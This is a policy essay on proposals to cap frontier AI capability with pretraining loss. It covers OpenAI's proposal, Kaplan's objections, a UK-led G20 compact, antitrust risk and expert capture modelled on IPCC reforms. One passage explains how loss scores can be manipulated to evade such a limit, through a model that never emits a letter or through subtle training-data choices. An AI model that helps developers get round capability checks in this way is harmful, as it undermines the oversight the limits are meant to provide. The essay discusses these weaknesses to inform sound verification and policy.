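Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. If the model assigns the right token a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options, and its loss is about 1.39. If that probability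 rises to 1/2, its perplexity falls to 2 and its loss to about 0.69.

OpenAI published the scores of its own models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts them at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and under 0.8 for the newest. These scores must be losses rather than perplexities, because perplexity cannot fall below 1, the value for perfect prediction. If the losses are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Over the same period as this seemingly modest gain, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level hacking and new results in mathematics.

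Loss is attractive in practice because it can keep distinguishing between strong models until one predicts text as well as anything could. Most tests stop being able to do this once models score close to full marks, which soon happens. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

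Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The proposed limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke it.

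This is a considerable change of position from 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and would need something like a global surveillance regime. The people they thanked included Jade Leung, who later worked on frontier AI for the British government.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

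His main point is that loss describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for results such as working code or a correct proof. A limit on loss would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as equals. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that the two models had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and attributes the difference largely to reinforcement learning.

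The history of OpenAI's models strengthens the objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, including its first reasoning models.

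Caputo (2025) had warned of this kind of mistake nearly two years earlier in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. He argued that new laws assumed AI would become more capable through ever larger pretraining runs, even as companies were turning to other methods.

Kaplan also expects that if a limit keeps companies from improving the first stage, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, and then advance very quickly once the limit rose.

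Loss is also easy to manipulate. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A company could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, the worst possible score. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but might miss a subtler one, such as an odd choice of training data.

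Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, though they think other ways of slowing AI would work better. They see its gaps as a reason to add more limits, and they expect that even a weak first standard would be easier to amend than to create. Companies might treat it as sufficient, but Larsen and colleagues think having any standard is worth that risk. Pachocki had already acknowledged several of the problems, including progress outside the first stage, and had asked for "other measurements". So he and Kaplan disagree less about whether to limit AI than about how much importance to give loss.

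### How the limit could become a norm

Developers would first need a test that gives comparable results. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so the same ability can produce different scores. An independent body could solve much of this by keeping a set of unpublished texts and calculating loss per byte instead of per token. Larsen and colleagues think this would be fairly easy.

Agreeing on the rest would be much harder. The developers would have to add a measure of what reinforcement learning contributes, choose a first limit, and define the milestone that lets a company pass it. A milestone like "until we can monitor the model" is too vague, because every company would say it had met it. The developers would also need a referee with access to their training data and methods, and a penalty for breaking the limit.

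Other proposals are competing for the same role. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable, while letting them use the rest for safety. This avoids measuring capability, but someone must decide which work counts as making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies avoid the limit by relabeling capabilities work.

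In September 2023, METR had a developer ready to publish a policy within days of METR's own post. OpenAI has called for limits, but neither it nor Anthropic has yet announced one for itself. Only a handful of companies would need to agree at first, far fewer than the states in a normal treaty, but one strong developer outside the agreement could make the others abandon it. Publishing loss scores is more likely to become a norm in the near term. Anthropic published its curve only 12 days after OpenAI and gave up little by doing so.

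### The Manchester Compact

On the day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

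Japan had used its G7 and G20 presidencies in a similar way, but by 2019 it could offer the G20 a finished OECD text, whereas Britain has four subjects and about a year to work on them.

It could save time by borrowing from the OECD. The OECD's revised principles already include language on overriding or shutting down dangerous systems, which would do for a paragraph on human control, and companies already describe their risks in the OECD's questionnaire for the G7. Independent checks would be new to the G20 and are the part most likely to be cut back in negotiation, because the G20 works by consensus and its members include the governments whose companies inspectors would visit. Governments may again agree only to take note of their own duties, as they did in 2019.

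Japan was also more persistent. Its communications ministry worked on AI principles for four years under several ministers, whereas the British plan is so far closely tied to Burnham, who will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Britain also refused to sign the Paris summit's statement as recently as February 2025. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law. A sceptic might see this as a way to postpone the law.

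### Do the old conditions still hold?

Advisers had an easier time with the early principles partly because of circumstances unrelated to their skill, some of which still exist.

| Condition | Early principles | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low political stakes | In 2016 the G7's annex listed AI principles alongside museum digitisation | Heads of government campaign on control of AI, and a vote on a scientific panel splits the great powers |
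| Few competing texts | Many private lists, but no intergovernmental one until May 2019 | OECD, G20, UNESCO, G7, EU, Council of Europe and Californian texts, plus an American accord |
| Interested host state | Japan | The United Kingdom |
| Willing secretariat | The OECD, with a Japanese official on loan | The OECD, the UN and the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Cheap agreement | Heavily qualified principles that nobody enforced | Still possible for general principles; a limit on capability would cost developers sales |

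A competent adviser can therefore still find a host and a secretariat. The competing texts matter because a government that dislikes one can point to another. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September 2026 on a voluntary agreement between the White House and six companies that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the agreement's message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the agreement binding.

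The accord could also help the advisers. Altman has argued that a discussion of perplexity would further the accord's aim of common safety standards. If he is right, a limit might reach other countries through Washington, without involving the UN or the G20.

Rivalry between states is a bigger obstacle to a limit on capability than it was to a list of principles. China could endorse the OECD's wording in 2019 without slowing any Chinese company. Under a limit, both China and the United States would have to hold back models they expect to bring military and economic advantages, and each would need to believe the other was doing the same.

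That belief would depend on verification, which the early principles were too vague to need. Checking a loss score requires access to the model, which developers guard closely. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusual access to the company and could publish their main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

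It is reasonable to withhold details of how to speed up AI research, because publishing them would undermine any attempt to slow it. But withholding them means that outsiders have to trust METR. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Having several would help, since a second group could contradict the first, but Anthropic would still choose the evaluators unless a law or treaty determined who got access.

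The companies may also face legal trouble if they agree among themselves, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and a joint promise not to improve a product beyond a certain level looks a lot like the kind it restricts. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers had sued the companies over their leaders' public support for slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

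Pachocki's version may carry slightly less antitrust risk because, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the limits individually. But a court could still infer an agreement if they all chose the same limit in the same month. A statute would largely remove the problem, since the companies would be following the law rather than conspiring with each other. Pachocki seems to want one eventually. In September he called for voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, as Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

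### Who should be steering?

Critics of expert influence worry most about capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this happens. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence the researchers whom governments consult, without having to lobby officials. The sample was small, and the findings reflect what the interviewees believed.

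The capability limit is an obvious case to worry about because OpenAI proposed the measure, published the first data and would be subject to the result. In Fortune (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that an earlier set of OpenAI's policy ideas had good suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But he pointed out that OpenAI executives were also behind a political fund that lobbies for industry-friendly rules, and that Brockman was a major donor. Brockman is now asking for limits on AI. He may have changed his mind, or he may prefer limits that his own company has designed.

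On the other hand, OpenAI gave its competitors useful information and proposed a rule that would restrict its own products. Nobody outside the companies had the data to propose the rule first. Excluding company scientists would remove a conflict of interest, but also much of the relevant knowledge.

A second complaint is that the experts come from too narrow a circle. Research on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988, suggests that including experts from many countries does not fully solve this. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera et al., 2016) traced the careers of experts who had assessed ways to cut emissions. American and British institutions had trained a disproportionate number of them, and a small group of them regularly wrote papers together. The UN's AI panel represents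 far more countries than the OECD's expert group did, but its members could still have studied in the same few departments or worked for the same few companies.

Defenders of expert steering reply that the alternatives are slow. UNESCO needed two years to agree on a non-binding text, and frontier models change a great deal in that time. Most governments also lack staff who can judge whether a reported loss score is accurate. Defenders add that experts cannot impose anything, since the United States voted against the UN panel and Meta declined to sign the EU's code.

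States can refuse a norm, but this power protects some of them much better than others. The United States can reject a norm and carry on. A small country whose citizens use American or Chinese models has little to refuse, because the developer will apply whatever limit it has agreed to elsewhere. The right to refuse a finished text also helps little when the early drafters have already settled its subjects, as happened with UNESCO's ten principles. Expert steering is easiest to defend when experts assess the evidence and governments choose the rule, and hardest when the same people do both.

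### Disclosure, rotation and open records

The IPCC has tried most of the usual remedies. In 2007 it published a badly wrong claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Reviewers had questioned the sentence before publication, but the authors did not properly address their comments. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures and recommended a strict conflict-of-interest policy, shorter terms for the leaders and better handling of reviewers' comments.

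Disclosing conflicts of interest is the cheapest of these measures, and AI panels should require it. Relevant interests include an adviser's shares, employer and research funding, and also recent job offers, because people in this field often move between companies, institutes and governments. Disclosure does not remove the conflict, though, and if nearly every qualified expert has some tie to a developer, it does not help readers decide whom to believe. Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding and more technical expertise within governments, which would be expensive but would give officials other experts to consult.

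Rotation would stop one person from leading every panel. Bengio has chaired every edition of the International AI Safety Report so far, and led part of the EU's code at the same time. He is well qualified, but no field should depend so heavily on one person's judgement. However, frequent changes of adviser shift power to the secretariat, whose staff stay, as Karine Perset did at the OECD. Fixed terms for experts therefore require similar limits on, or at least close scrutiny of, the staff who write the drafts.

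Publishing drafting records would probably do the most good. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the replies to them, so outsiders could see that someone had caught the glacier error. Similar records would show who removed the "red lines" from the EU's ethics guidelines, so outsiders wouldn't have to rely on disappointed participants to find out. Releasing the records after the text is final would let participants change their minds in private while still making those changes public later.

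The IPCC also shows the limits of openness. Governments approve its summaries line by line, and in 2014 they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The full report kept the figures, so anyone could see what governments had cut, but the summary still left them out.

Some of the record on frontier AI will have to remain secret. METR's report on Anthropic offers a reasonable compromise. METR had the right to state when the company had removed something and whether the findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A panel that advises governments on capability limits could do the same, and let a second group with access to all the evidence confirm that the list is accurate.
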